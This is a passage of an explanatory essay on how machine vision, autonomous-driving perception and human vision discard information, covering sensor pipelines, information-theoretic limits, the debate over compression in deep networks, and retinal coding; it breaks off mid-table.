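# Input reduction and its failures in human vision, machine vision and autonomous vehicles

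## From sensor data to a recognised object

Machine vision is the part of computing that turns sensor readings into usable statements about the world: this picture contains a bus, a pedestrian stands eleven metres ahead, brake. Human vision does comparable work with an eye and a brain. In both cases the raw intake is far larger than anything that could guide an action, so most stages hand on less than they received. Input reduction is the general name for any such step, whether it samples, averages, selects or classifies. (Language researchers also use the phrase for something narrower: in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) it names a test that deletes words from a question.)

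Most of this reduction is harmless. A driver braking for a bus does not need to know the colour of its rivets. Reduction causes problems when a step discards information the task needs.

### One frame, from light to label

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists the working parts of a car's camera as a lens, a Bayer filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor. The Bayer filter is a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor, so each cell measures brightness in only one colour. The processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring cells and produces a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. These values don't record distance. A small bus nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels, so any later estimate of depth is an inference.

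A 1920 × 1080 frame has 2,073,600 pixels. At 8 bits for each of three colours, it takes 49.8 million bits. Many image classifiers accept only a much smaller square, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software shrinks the frame first. In the experiments of *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), a phone took pictures of 3024 × 3024 pixels and the classifier received 224 × 224, so each remaining row replaced 13.5 rows of the original. The classifier then picks a label. Specifying one of 1,000 equally likely labels takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

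| What exists at this stage | Bits | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One second of video, 1920 × 1080, 30 frames | 1,493 million | – |
| One frame | 49.8 million | 1/30 |
| The frame resized to 224 × 224 | 1.2 million | about 1/41 |
| One label out of 1,000 | about 10 | about 1/120,000 |

The reduction from frame to label is therefore about five million to one. This ratio compares storage sizes, which overstate the information in a frame because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Pictures compress well for the same reason, but even with a generous allowance for compression, the reduction is still very large.

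### What happens inside the network

A neural network is a series of layers that do arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. The first list is the image's pixel values. The numbers in later lists are called features, and they rise and fall with some property of the image, perhaps an edge at a certain angle in an early layer and something wheel-like in a late one. The features at a given layer make up a representation, the internal description that later stages use. A classifier is a network whose last layer converts features into a probability for each possible label. An object detector does this for many regions of the image and adds a box around each object it finds.

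Nobody sets the weights by hand. Apperceptive's *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a vision scientist who worked on self-driving cars, explains the usual recipe with a bus detector. People collect a few hundred thousand pictures of buses and as many similar pictures without one, label them, and hold back about a tenth for testing. For each of the other pictures a program computes a training loss, a single number for how wrong the network's answer was. A common choice is cross-entropy:

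loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If "bus" was correct and got 0.9, the loss is 0.11; if it got 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

No term in that formula refers to windows or passengers. Using any regularity that separates the bus pictures from the rest will lower the loss, and a property that never helps may not survive into the late features. The same loss, cross-entropy, trains parts of current driving models. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that it trains the part of NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo that writes out reasons for a manoeuvre. The part that produces the manoeuvre has a different loss. Training blends a recorded action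 sequence with random noise and penalises errors in the network's estimate of the direction from the noise to the recording.

### What camera, lidar and radar measure

Autonomous cars usually carry other sensors as well as cameras. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded the driving data in *nuScenes* in Boston and Singapore, using six cameras, five radars and one lidar. Cameras capture edges, colour and lighting but locate objects poorly in depth. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives accurate positions for a cloud of points, typically out to 50–150 metres, but no colour. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way. It reaches 200–300 metres and measures speed directly, from the change in frequency when a wave bounces off a moving object, but it produces fewer and less exact points than lidar. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that metals amplify a radar signal, while wood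 is virtually transparent to it.

Each sensor reduces the scene before any software runs. The nuScenes lidar turns 20 times a second and returns at most 1.4 million points a second, or 70,000 per turn, compared with 1.44 million pixels in a single camera image. The lidar's 32 beams cover 40 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 1.1 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres.

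*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception* reports that lidar performs well in varied weather, but *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) warns that heavy rain or fog can degrade it. The difference presumably depends on how heavy the rain or fog is. Engineers respond with sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that one sensor's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. Sensors can compensate for each other in this way only for properties that at least two of them can measure.

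### From features to a driving decision

In a conventional driving system, perception produces an object list, which gives the type, position and speed of each tracked object. The system uses this list to plan. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) compares two open-source platforms, Autoware and Apollo. Both extract attributes such as position, size and orientation and send them to prediction and planning.

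In nuScenes, each object is a box described by seven numbers (three for position, three for size, one for heading), and an average annotated moment contains 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles. That makes 189 numbers, or about 6,000 bits at 32 bits each. The six camera images from the same moment hold 207 million bits before compression, roughly 34,000 times as much, not counting the lidar and radar data.

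In early systems, a programmer decided what went on the list, and the entry for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that such a scheme will keep some useless facts and discard others that might be crucial. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told the newsletter, "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

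Training now determines much of the information that Waymo's software extracts from sensor data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for each entry. A second network, built for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, uses camera data. A decoder turns the output of both into a path for the car. Tsui's conference slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show the same arrangement. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, errors in the final driving decision during training produce corrections that run back through all three parts, so the embeddings come to hold information that helped the driving. This account is partly inferred from an older Waymo paper, and the company has published few details.

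*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a design that goes from pixels to a path without producing a list of objects in between. It cuts an image of 448 × 280 pixels into 640 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, then halves the grid in both directions. This leaves 160 visual tokens, each a vector that represents one piece of the image. A vector can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the token count alone does not show how much information has been lost. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, traced the released code from end to end. The model takes the four latest images from each of four cameras, a short text prompt and the car's own path over the past 1.6 seconds. It returns 64 pairs of values, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

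Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, described the company's system in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at a workshop in Honolulu. Third-party notes under the same title put the input at 2 billion tokens and the output at two, the next steering and acceleration values. The camera figures in the notes (seven cameras, 36 frames a second, 5 megapixels, 30 seconds of history, patches of 5 × 5 pixels) give about 1.5 billion tokens, so the 2 billion figure is only a rough one.

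### Why systems discard so much

Time is the most obvious constraint. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.75 metres. On a desktop machine, Jeon and colleagues measured about 250 milliseconds for preparing the inputs, before any network had run. The hardware differs, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they suggest how little time there is to spare. Computing capacity and energy are also limited. Waymo's largest models are too big to run on its vehicles, and the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

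A car with six to ten cameras would produce thousands of patch tokens at each moment, too many for real-time use according to *Alpamayo-R1*. *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a method that merges the camera views into one three-dimensional description before producing tokens. The method used up to 72% fewer tokens and ran up to 50% faster, and its planned paths matched recorded drives as closely as those planned from patch tokens. Much of the information in the patches was evidently redundant for planning those paths. However, an average over many drives is weaker evidence about rare scenes in which one small detail matters.

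Even a computer with no limits would have to ignore some of its input to recognise objects. There are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, and no training collection can contain more than a tiny fraction of them. To recognise a bus in a new picture, a network must generalise, which means treating the picture like others from its training despite different paint, a different sky and a shift of a few pixels.

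A collision occurs when a system gives two different inputs the same representation. Designers want collisions between two pictures of the same bus. But if a bus and a delivery truck use the same wheel, and a crop leaves only the wheel, the cropped pictures are identical and no later stage can tell the vehicles apart, however well it works (this can be proved in general). The system then has a blind spot, which is a difference between inputs that matters for the task but that the system cannot act on.

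### Discarded, misread, or answered wrongly

A wrong output does not show where the fault occurred. The necessary information may never have reached the later stages, it may have arrived and been processed incorrectly, or the system may have recognised the scene correctly and chosen the wrong action. Each error needs a different repair. A better camera, for example, will not fix a bad rule about right of way. The evidence on vision failures therefore needs to be sorted by these three types of error.

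Traffic lights are an everyday example of discarded information. Many contain LEDs that switch on and off too fast for people to notice. All About Circuits' *Automotive Image Sensor Eliminates Flicker from LED Traffic Lights* explains that a camera with a short exposure can miss the pulses. If an LED is lit for 1 millisecond in every 10, and the camera takes 1-millisecond exposures at random times, 80% of frames will show a dark lamp. A longer exposure catches the pulses but can reduce the range of brightness that the sensor can handle. Sensor fusion does not help because, as TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?* points out, the camera is the only main automotive sensor that registers colour.

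A detector might mistake a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian. The camera records the border of the advertisement and the flat panel around it, so the error comes from misreading information that the system kept.

Researchers can test for this by comparing what a network's features contain with what its output does. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and put the question to six vision-language models, which answer in text. On 83 samples where the blur had barely changed one model's output, a simple classifier trained on the features of each model's image encoder could tell blurred from sharp pictures with 72–79% accuracy. The models' top answer changed in only 2–11% of these cases. Some of that stability is due to how the samples were chosen, and detecting a blur is easier than encoding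 the fact that the question asked for. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested for that fact more directly. In three models, they could read evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. Neither study tested driving software.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could recognise a school bus correctly and still take the wrong action. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, cars stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early. The software had concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should therefore move. The behaviour began with an August 2025 release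 that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The remedy was new software that no longer ranks clearing the way above staying put for the bus.

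## When discarding information must cause errors

Recognition systems discard nearly all of their input. It can be proved that every compressed representation loses some information, but whether the loss is important depends on what the system has to do and how serious its mistakes are. Very small pictures are enough to show why.

### Sixteen pictures, four codes

Four pixels in two rows of two, each black or white, can form 16 different pictures. An encoder is any rule that assigns each picture a code. If only four codes exist, each stands for four pictures on average, so at least one must stand for four or more, whatever the rule. An encoder that keeps only the top row assigns exactly four pictures to each code. One that counts white pixels but stops at three assigns 1, 4, 6 and 5 pictures to its codes.

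In general, if n bits go in and b bits come out, an average of 2 to the power of n − b inputs share each code. For a resized frame of 1.2 million bits and a label of about 10 bits, that exponent is still about 1.2 million. Any system that ends in a short list of labels must therefore give the same label to many different inputs. People also cannot tell some physically different images apart, and vision scientists call such images metamers.

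The argument applies only if the number of codes is limited, and some representations seem to have unlimited codes. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied transformers, the network design behind current language models. They proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal vectors, before and after training. Their proof treats the entries of a vector as real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. They also note that quantisation, which rounds each entry to one of a fixed set of values, can cause different prompts to produce the same vector.

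Real computers round numbers, so a vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each has only 2 to the power of 16,000 possible values. A prompt of 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 31,000 bits to specify, so some prompts must share a vector. Nikolaou and colleagues found no such collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, but if prompts were spread evenly over the possible values, a random pair would collide only about once in 2 to the power of 16,000 tries. The theorem and the counting argument are therefore compatible, and in practice a large enough vector can have a different value for every input the model will ever receive. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that this holds only for a restricted set of inputs. An arbitrary input built to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original.

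### What later stages cannot recover

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, puts a number on what a code keeps. Let Y be the answer to the question that matters, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the frame. Its entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between Y and the input X is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

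I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X. If a system computes its representation Z from X alone, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

The data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X), holds because X and Z together contain no more information about Y than X does alone. Splitting their joint information into a part from Z and a remainder gives I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z). The last term is the information X adds about Y once Z is known, and it cannot be negative. When it is zero, the two sides of the inequality are equal and Z is a sufficient representation for Y, meaning that it keeps all the information X has about Y.

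The encoder that keeps only the top row shows how much this depends on the question. If all 16 pictures are equally likely, the results in bits are:

| Question about the picture | Information in the picture | Information in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the top-left pixel white? | 1 | 1 |
| Are at least three pixels white? | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Is the bottom-left pixel white? | 1 | 0 |

The code is sufficient for the first question, useless for the last and of some help with the second.

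*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) applies the data processing inequality to a whole network. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information about the label cannot increase from one layer to the next. Making a later layer larger cannot restore a detail that an earlier layer discarded.

The inequality has two limits. It assumes that Z comes from X alone, so a second sensor, an earlier frame or a map can restore what one image has lost. It also does not account for the computation needed to extract information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Scrambling an image with a secret but reversible rule leaves the mutual information unchanged, although no practical detector could then find the bus. Processing cannot add information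 about a scene, but most of what a recognition network does is make the existing information usable.

### A task for every collision

The provable half of the claim is that an encoder f is insufficient for some task if it gives two different inputs the same code, f(x₁) = f(x₂). In one such task, the input X is x₁ or x₂ with equal probability, and Y records which one it is. X determines Y, so I(Y;X) = 1 bit. The code Z is the same in both cases, so I(Y;Z) = 0. Any later stage that receives only Z gives both inputs the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, and is wrong half the time.

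Conversely, if an encoder has no collisions, each code identifies its input, so the code is sufficient for every task. Lossless image formats make files smaller without collisions.

The theorem shows only that a collision makes errors unavoidable on *some* task, and the proof constructs that task just to expose the collision. The theorem does not show that anyone needs to tell x₁ from x₂.

### When a collision does no harm

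Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment allows thousands of harmless collisions, in which an encoder gives different inputs the same code. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary values representing points on a sphere, so there were 4,096 possible patterns. Rotating the sphere did not change the correct label, so the patterns fell into 64 groups whose members never needed different answers. An encoder could merge each group into one code, averaging 64 patterns per code, without losing any information about the label.

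Even a collision that loses information about Y can be harmless if the system has to act rather than report. Write C(a, x) for the cost of taking action a when the input is x. A system that has only the code z can do no better than the action with the lowest average cost over the inputs that share the code. Compared with a system that sees the input itself, its extra cost is

minₐ Σ p(x|z) C(a, x) − Σ p(x|z) minₐ C(a, x)

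where p(x|z) is the probability that the input is x, given the code z, the sums run over inputs and minₐ means the lowest value over all actions. The difference is zero exactly when a single action is best for every input that shares the code. If one image suggests a 60% chance of a pedestrian and another 90%, merging them loses information, but a car should brake for both.

Suppose a system cannot tell a stopped delivery truck from a school bus that is letting children off, and one in ten such vehicles is a bus. Waiting behind a truck carries a penalty of 1, passing a bus carries a penalty of 1,000, and the correct actions carry none. The average penalty is 100 if the system always passes and 0.9 if it always waits, so it should always wait. Being unable to tell the vehicles apart therefore adds an average penalty of 0.9 per encounter. If the system only had to avoid hitting the vehicle,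 being unable to tell them apart would add no penalty. Whether a representation is good or bad thus depends on the task and the penalties.

### Choosing what to lose

Shannon's rate-distortion theory asks how few bits are enough if some error is acceptable. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all encoders p(z|x) with E[d(X,Z)] ≤ D

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the encoder gives input x the code z, and the distortion d(x,z) measures how badly z represents x. E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, D is the largest average distortion allowed, and R(D) is the smallest number of bits per input that can achieve it. For a single pixel that is equally likely to be black or white, with distortion measured as the share of wrong pixels, R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability D of "yes". Allowing 11% of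 pixels to be wrong halves the number of bits needed. The encoder that keeps only the top row also uses half a bit per pixel, but guessing the bottom row leaves 25% of pixels wrong. Reaching 11% at half a bit per pixel requires encoding long runs of pixels together.

All of this depends on the choice of distortion measure, d. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue that choosing this measure arbitrarily amounts to choosing arbitrarily which features to keep. If distortion counts wrong pixels, erasing a distant pedestrian who covers 10 × 20 pixels of a 1920 × 1080 frame barely changes the score, because the pedestrian takes up only about 0.01% of the frame.

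Their alternative is to name the thing that matters and let it define the distortion. The information bottleneck looks for the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits kept about the input, and the second is the number kept about Y, for example the label of an image or the transcript of a sound recording. The number β sets how much a bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 the best encoder gives every input the same code, and as β grows it keeps more and more detail. The best encoder satisfies

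p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|x) / p(y|z)])

where ∝ means "in proportion to", p(z) is how often code z occurs, and p(y|x) and p(y|z) are the probabilities of answer y given the input and given the code. The sum runs over answers and measures how far the code's prediction of Y is from the input's own prediction. An input tends to get a code that predicts the same answers as the input does, so two inputs that support the same prediction can share a code freely. This is the principle behind the 64 groups. The formula contains no costs, however, so it treats confusing a bus with a truck as equally serious whether or not anyone could get hurt.

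### Do deep networks compress in this sense?

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks approach this optimum through ordinary training. If so, networks would discard mainly what the task does not need. The experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby seemed to confirm this. They trained small networks on the 4,096 patterns and tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label, which they computed by sorting each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. Information about the label rose during a short first phase, and information about the input fell during a much longer second phase. They believed this compression largely explained how deep networks avoid overfitting (memorising the training examples instead of learning a rule that works on new ones).

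Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and then changed the function that neurons apply to their summed inputs. The original function, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and is far more common in practice. With ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input only rose. They showed why with a model that has a single hidden neuron. As the neuron's weight grows during training, tanh pushes nearly all inputs towards −1 or 1, where they fall into the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so positive values keep spreading over more bins.

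The bins used to measure information were not part of the network. Without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer computed from it is generally infinite, so the measured fall in information depends on the measuring method. Saxe and colleagues also saw the same compression after removing the randomness from training, which the original theory had said caused it. Some of their networks compressed without generalising, and others generalised without compressing. One result did support the original intuition, because when some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about them. However, this happened while the networks were learning the task, not in a later phase.

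In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) quote a response declaring that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Estimation was a large part of the problem. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 studies, of which five found no compression and nine had inconsistent results. In his example of 512 data points in four classes, the estimated information about the input can be close to zero, 2 bits (one code per class) or 9 bits (one code per point) for the same network, depending on the width of the bins. He argues that information plane plots often show geometric compression, in which points of the same class move closer together but stay distinct. He found the evidence against a causal link between compression and good generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

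Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) later ran a cleaner test in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. They trained 375 networks in which the neurons of the layers under study output only 0 or 1, which makes the mutual information finite. They concentrated on layers of about ten neurons, because 10,000 test images are too few for a reliable estimate in much wider layers. Most experiments showed compression of 25% or more from the peak. One network was 96.8% accurate with a last hidden layer that had collapsed to little more than ten patterns, apparently one for each of the ten digits it had to recognise. However, across 19 comparisons, more compression went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 and significantly higher accuracy in four. Nothnagel and Geiger's explanation is that a layer can lose bits by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task, and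 the bit count alone does not distinguish the two.

Recent work on language models also supports the theory. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, first gained information during training and then slowly compressed towards the bottleneck bound. Smaller models had difficulty doing so, and models closer to the bound scored better on six benchmarks. The paper's estimator sorts vectors softly by direction, so Geiger's geometric reading may apply here too. The correlation between models also doesn't show whether compression causes the better scores.

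The experiments on small networks therefore show that compression is common but not required for good performance. They do not show that networks discard only information they don't need for their tasks.

### One event in a million

Even perfect bottleneck compression would leave a gap, because mutual information is an average. Suppose an event occurs in one input out of a million. The entropy of the question "is it happening now?" is

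−0.000001 × log₂(0.000001) − 0.999999 × log₂(0.999999) ≈ 0.00002 bits

Knowing whether an image contains a one-in-a-million event provides an average of about 0.00002 bits of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides 1 bit, almost 50,000 times as much. An encoder trained to minimise average error can ignore the event and make only one more mistake per million images. In principle, the information bottleneck objective favours keeping the answer whenever β, the weight on information about the answer, is above 1. If the image settles the question, storing the answer adds the same 0.00002 bits to the information kept about the image and to the information about the answer, so the objective improves by about (β − 1) × 0.00002. With β = 10, the improvement is about 0.0002 bits, which random fluctuations in training could easily hide. The training set may also have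 no example of the event, since 300,000 random images have a 74% chance of containing none.

Now add costs. Let an ordinary error cost 1 and occur 1% of the time, and let missing the rare event cost 10 million.

| Error | Probability | Cost | Expected loss per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Missing the rare event | 0.000001 | 10,000,000 | 10 |

The event that barely affects the average error accounts for 99.9% of the expected loss. A system that cannot detect this event could act as if it were always happening, but a car that brakes for everything is not much use. If each needless precaution causes as much loss as an ordinary error, this strategy reduces the expected loss from 10 to about 1, which is still 100 times the loss from ordinary errors.

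Rate-distortion theory can accommodate such an event if the distortion measure reflects the harm of missing it. For example, an encoder that ignored the event would then exceed a limit of D = 0.02. Keeping the information would take only about 0.00002 extra bits per input on average. The obstacle is that someone has to know beforehand that the event matters and assign a distortion to missing it, and the training data have to contain it.

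### Redundancy and its limits

One objection is that counting all conceivable images exaggerates the problem. Natural images are highly redundant, which is why they compress well. Most possible pixel grids look like static and will never come out of a camera, so an encoder can remove a great deal without losing anything that occurs in practice.

Measurements support the objection. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well a simple decoder could reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output. Four layers of one image classifier all reduced 1,152 numbers to 128, yet the decoder could recover from 38% to 85% of the variation, depending on the layer. The number of independent directions in which the patches varied predicted the loss better than the ninefold reduction did. Layers lost almost nothing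 when their output had enough dimensions to represent all of those directions.

Redundancy depends on how often each kind of image occurs, so it is a property of a distribution, not of any single image. Lossless formats give common patterns short codes and unusual ones long codes, so an unusual image makes a larger file but can still be recovered exactly. Many vision systems instead reduce every image to a fixed size. A classifier resizes every frame to the same grid, and the driving model Alpamayo-R1 turns each image into 160 tokens whether it shows an empty road or a crash. With a fixed size, an encoder fitted to common scenes can be accurate on average only because other scenes are rare.

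If four of the 16 pictures (all black, all white, white on top, white below) make up 99.9% of what a camera sees, four codes are enough to tell those four apart. The other 12 have to share codes with them, so a system that always decodes to a common picture is wrong 0.1% of the time. In a new place where the 12 pictures are more common, the error rate rises with their share. An attacker who controls what the camera sees can show only those 12 and make the system wrong every time.

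## What human vision leaves out

The human eye also has a fixed-size output of about a million nerve fibres. Evolution and experience have adapted its signals to common scenes and needs. Some information is lost permanently, but in other cases the brain keeps information that the person never reports.

### Three numbers for a whole spectrum

In daylight, people see with cones, which are light-sensitive cells in the retina at the back of the eye. There are three types, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum. A cone does not register which wavelengths it absorbed, only a weighted total:

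r = Σ s(λ) L(λ)

Here L(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ, s(λ) is the cone type's sensitivity to it, and the sum runs over the visible spectrum. A spectrum measured every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 has 31 values, which the cones reduce to three. The light can therefore change in 28 independent directions without changing any cone's response.

Lights that differ physically but produce the same responses in the three cone types are colour metamers. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Isaac Newton knew a mixture of lights could match the colour of a single wavelength. Such matches led to the theory of three colour channels more than a century before physiologists found the three cone types. Screens have no yellow light source, so they exploit the same loss of information by mixing red and green light in proportions that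 affect the cones as yellow light would. A camera's colour filters differ from the cones, so two colours that look identical to a person can differ to a camera, and vice versa.

Besides the cones, a few cells deeper in the retina also respond to light, using a pigment of their own called melanopsin. *Form vision from melanopsin in humans* used pairs of greyscale pictures of 19 everyday scenes, matched for the cones but differing in their effect on melanopsin. The centre of each picture was covered. People tended to choose the version with more melanopsin contrast as the one with more distinct patterns, so metamers for the cones can still look different to a person.

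### Sharp at the centre, missing at the disc

The retina samples a scene finely only at the fovea, which covers the central 1–2 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. According to *A Neural Computation for Visual Acuity in the Presence of Eye Movements*, one cone there collects light from a patch about 1/120 of a degree wide. At 50 metres that patch is about 7 millimetres wide, whereas the beams of the nuScenes lidar are 1.1 metres apart. Each foveal cone sends signals to about two ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve.

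Outside the fovea, cones have to share optic nerve fibres. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives totals of 6 million cones and 1 million fibres for one eye. People rarely notice the coarse sampling because they see detail wherever they look. Vision scientists call the resulting impression that everything is sharp "subjective inflation".

The retina has no light-sensitive cells at the optic disc, where the nerve fibres leave the eye. This creates a blind spot about 15 degrees to the outer side of the centre of gaze. It is about 5 degrees wide, enough to cover a car at 50 metres. The other eye normally supplies the missing part of the view. With one eye closed, the brain fills the gap with the surrounding colour or pattern.

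In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (2017), Ehinger and colleagues showed people two striped discs, one partly inside the eye's blind spot, and asked which had unbroken stripes. When both looked unbroken, people tended to choose the disc that the brain had partly filled in, although they had less evidence about it. The brain apparently does not reliably flag what it has filled in as a guess.

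### Edges instead of brightness levels

The retina compares the light at neighbouring points before it sends signals to the brain. Many ganglion cells respond roughly to the difference between the light at the centre of a small region and the light around it. If both have a brightness of 100, the difference is zero. If the centre has a brightness of 200 and its surroundings average 150, the difference is 50. These cells therefore respond strongly at edges and weakly to even surfaces. This comparison helps to explain why a grey square looks lighter on black than on white.

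In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954), Fred Attneave explained why this might be useful. Most points in a scene resemble their neighbours, so the information is concentrated at contours, especially where they change direction. When he marked 38 points of sharp curvature on a drawing of a sleeping cat and joined them with straight lines, the cat was still recognisable. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory cells recode their input to remove such redundancy and so send more information with fewer nerve impulses, an idea that became known as efficient coding. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) applies rate-distortion theory to actions such as pointing at a target, and adds that acquiring and representing each bit uses resources.

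*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, describes a reduction closely fitted to a frog's needs. They recorded from fibres in a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of it, and sorted most fibres into four groups, which responded to lasting edges, small convex objects, moving edges and dimming. A fibre in the convexity group fired when a small dark object moved into its region, but not for a large one or a still background. Such a fibre is nearly a fly detector, and it works well where small, dark, moving things are mostly food. But Lettvin and colleagues also reported that a frog will starve among motionless flies and will snap at almost any small object dangled in front of it.

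### Camouflage and exaggerated signals

Camouflage exploits vision's reliance on edges. Cuthill and colleagues tested this in *Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching* (2005) by pinning paper triangles, each with a dead mealworm, to oak trees. All the patterned triangles had colours taken from bark, but birds took longer to eat the mealworms on triangles whose markings ran to the edge than on those with markings only inside. Markings at the edge create false contours and break up the true one. The bird's eye still receives the triangle's outline, but the bird misreads it. If the triangle matched the bark perfectly, there would be no outline to detect.

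Animals can also respond more strongly to an exaggerated signal than to a natural one. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In experiments published in 1950, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own. These animals respond to a few features that normally identify a parent or an egg, and a response that keeps growing beyond the natural range of those features ordinarily does them no harm.

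Carel ten Cate reported in 2009 that gull chicks in Tinbergen's first tests had pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen thought this was due to the way he had presented the models, so he applied a correction, which later accounts left out. When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment, the chicks did prefer red.

### From ten million bits to ten

Estimates of how much information the eye sends depend on what researchers count. For *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them films with natural kinds of motion. Each film lasted 20–27 seconds and ran 60–100 times. They treated differences in a cell's firing between repeats of the same moment as noise, and subtracted the entropy of that noise from the entropy of all the cell's firing. This gave 6–13 bits a second per cell, depending on the type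 of cell. Multiplying each type's rate by its number of cells and adding the results gave 875,000 bits a second for about 100,000 ganglion cells. A human eye has about ten times as many, so at the same rates it would send nearly 9 million bits a second. Both totals count each cell's information separately, but neighbouring cells send some of the same information, so the true figures would be lower.

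Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit of 100 million bits a second for the optic nerve, assuming a million fibres that each fire 50 times a second under strong stimulation and carry 2 bits per impulse. In response to Koch and colleagues' films, the average cell of each type fired only 3–8 times a second. *The restless brain* quotes a lower figure for the optic nerve and adds one for the brain's first visual area.

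| Stage | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye, capacity | 1.6 billion | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve, capacity | up to 100 million | Zheng and Meister |
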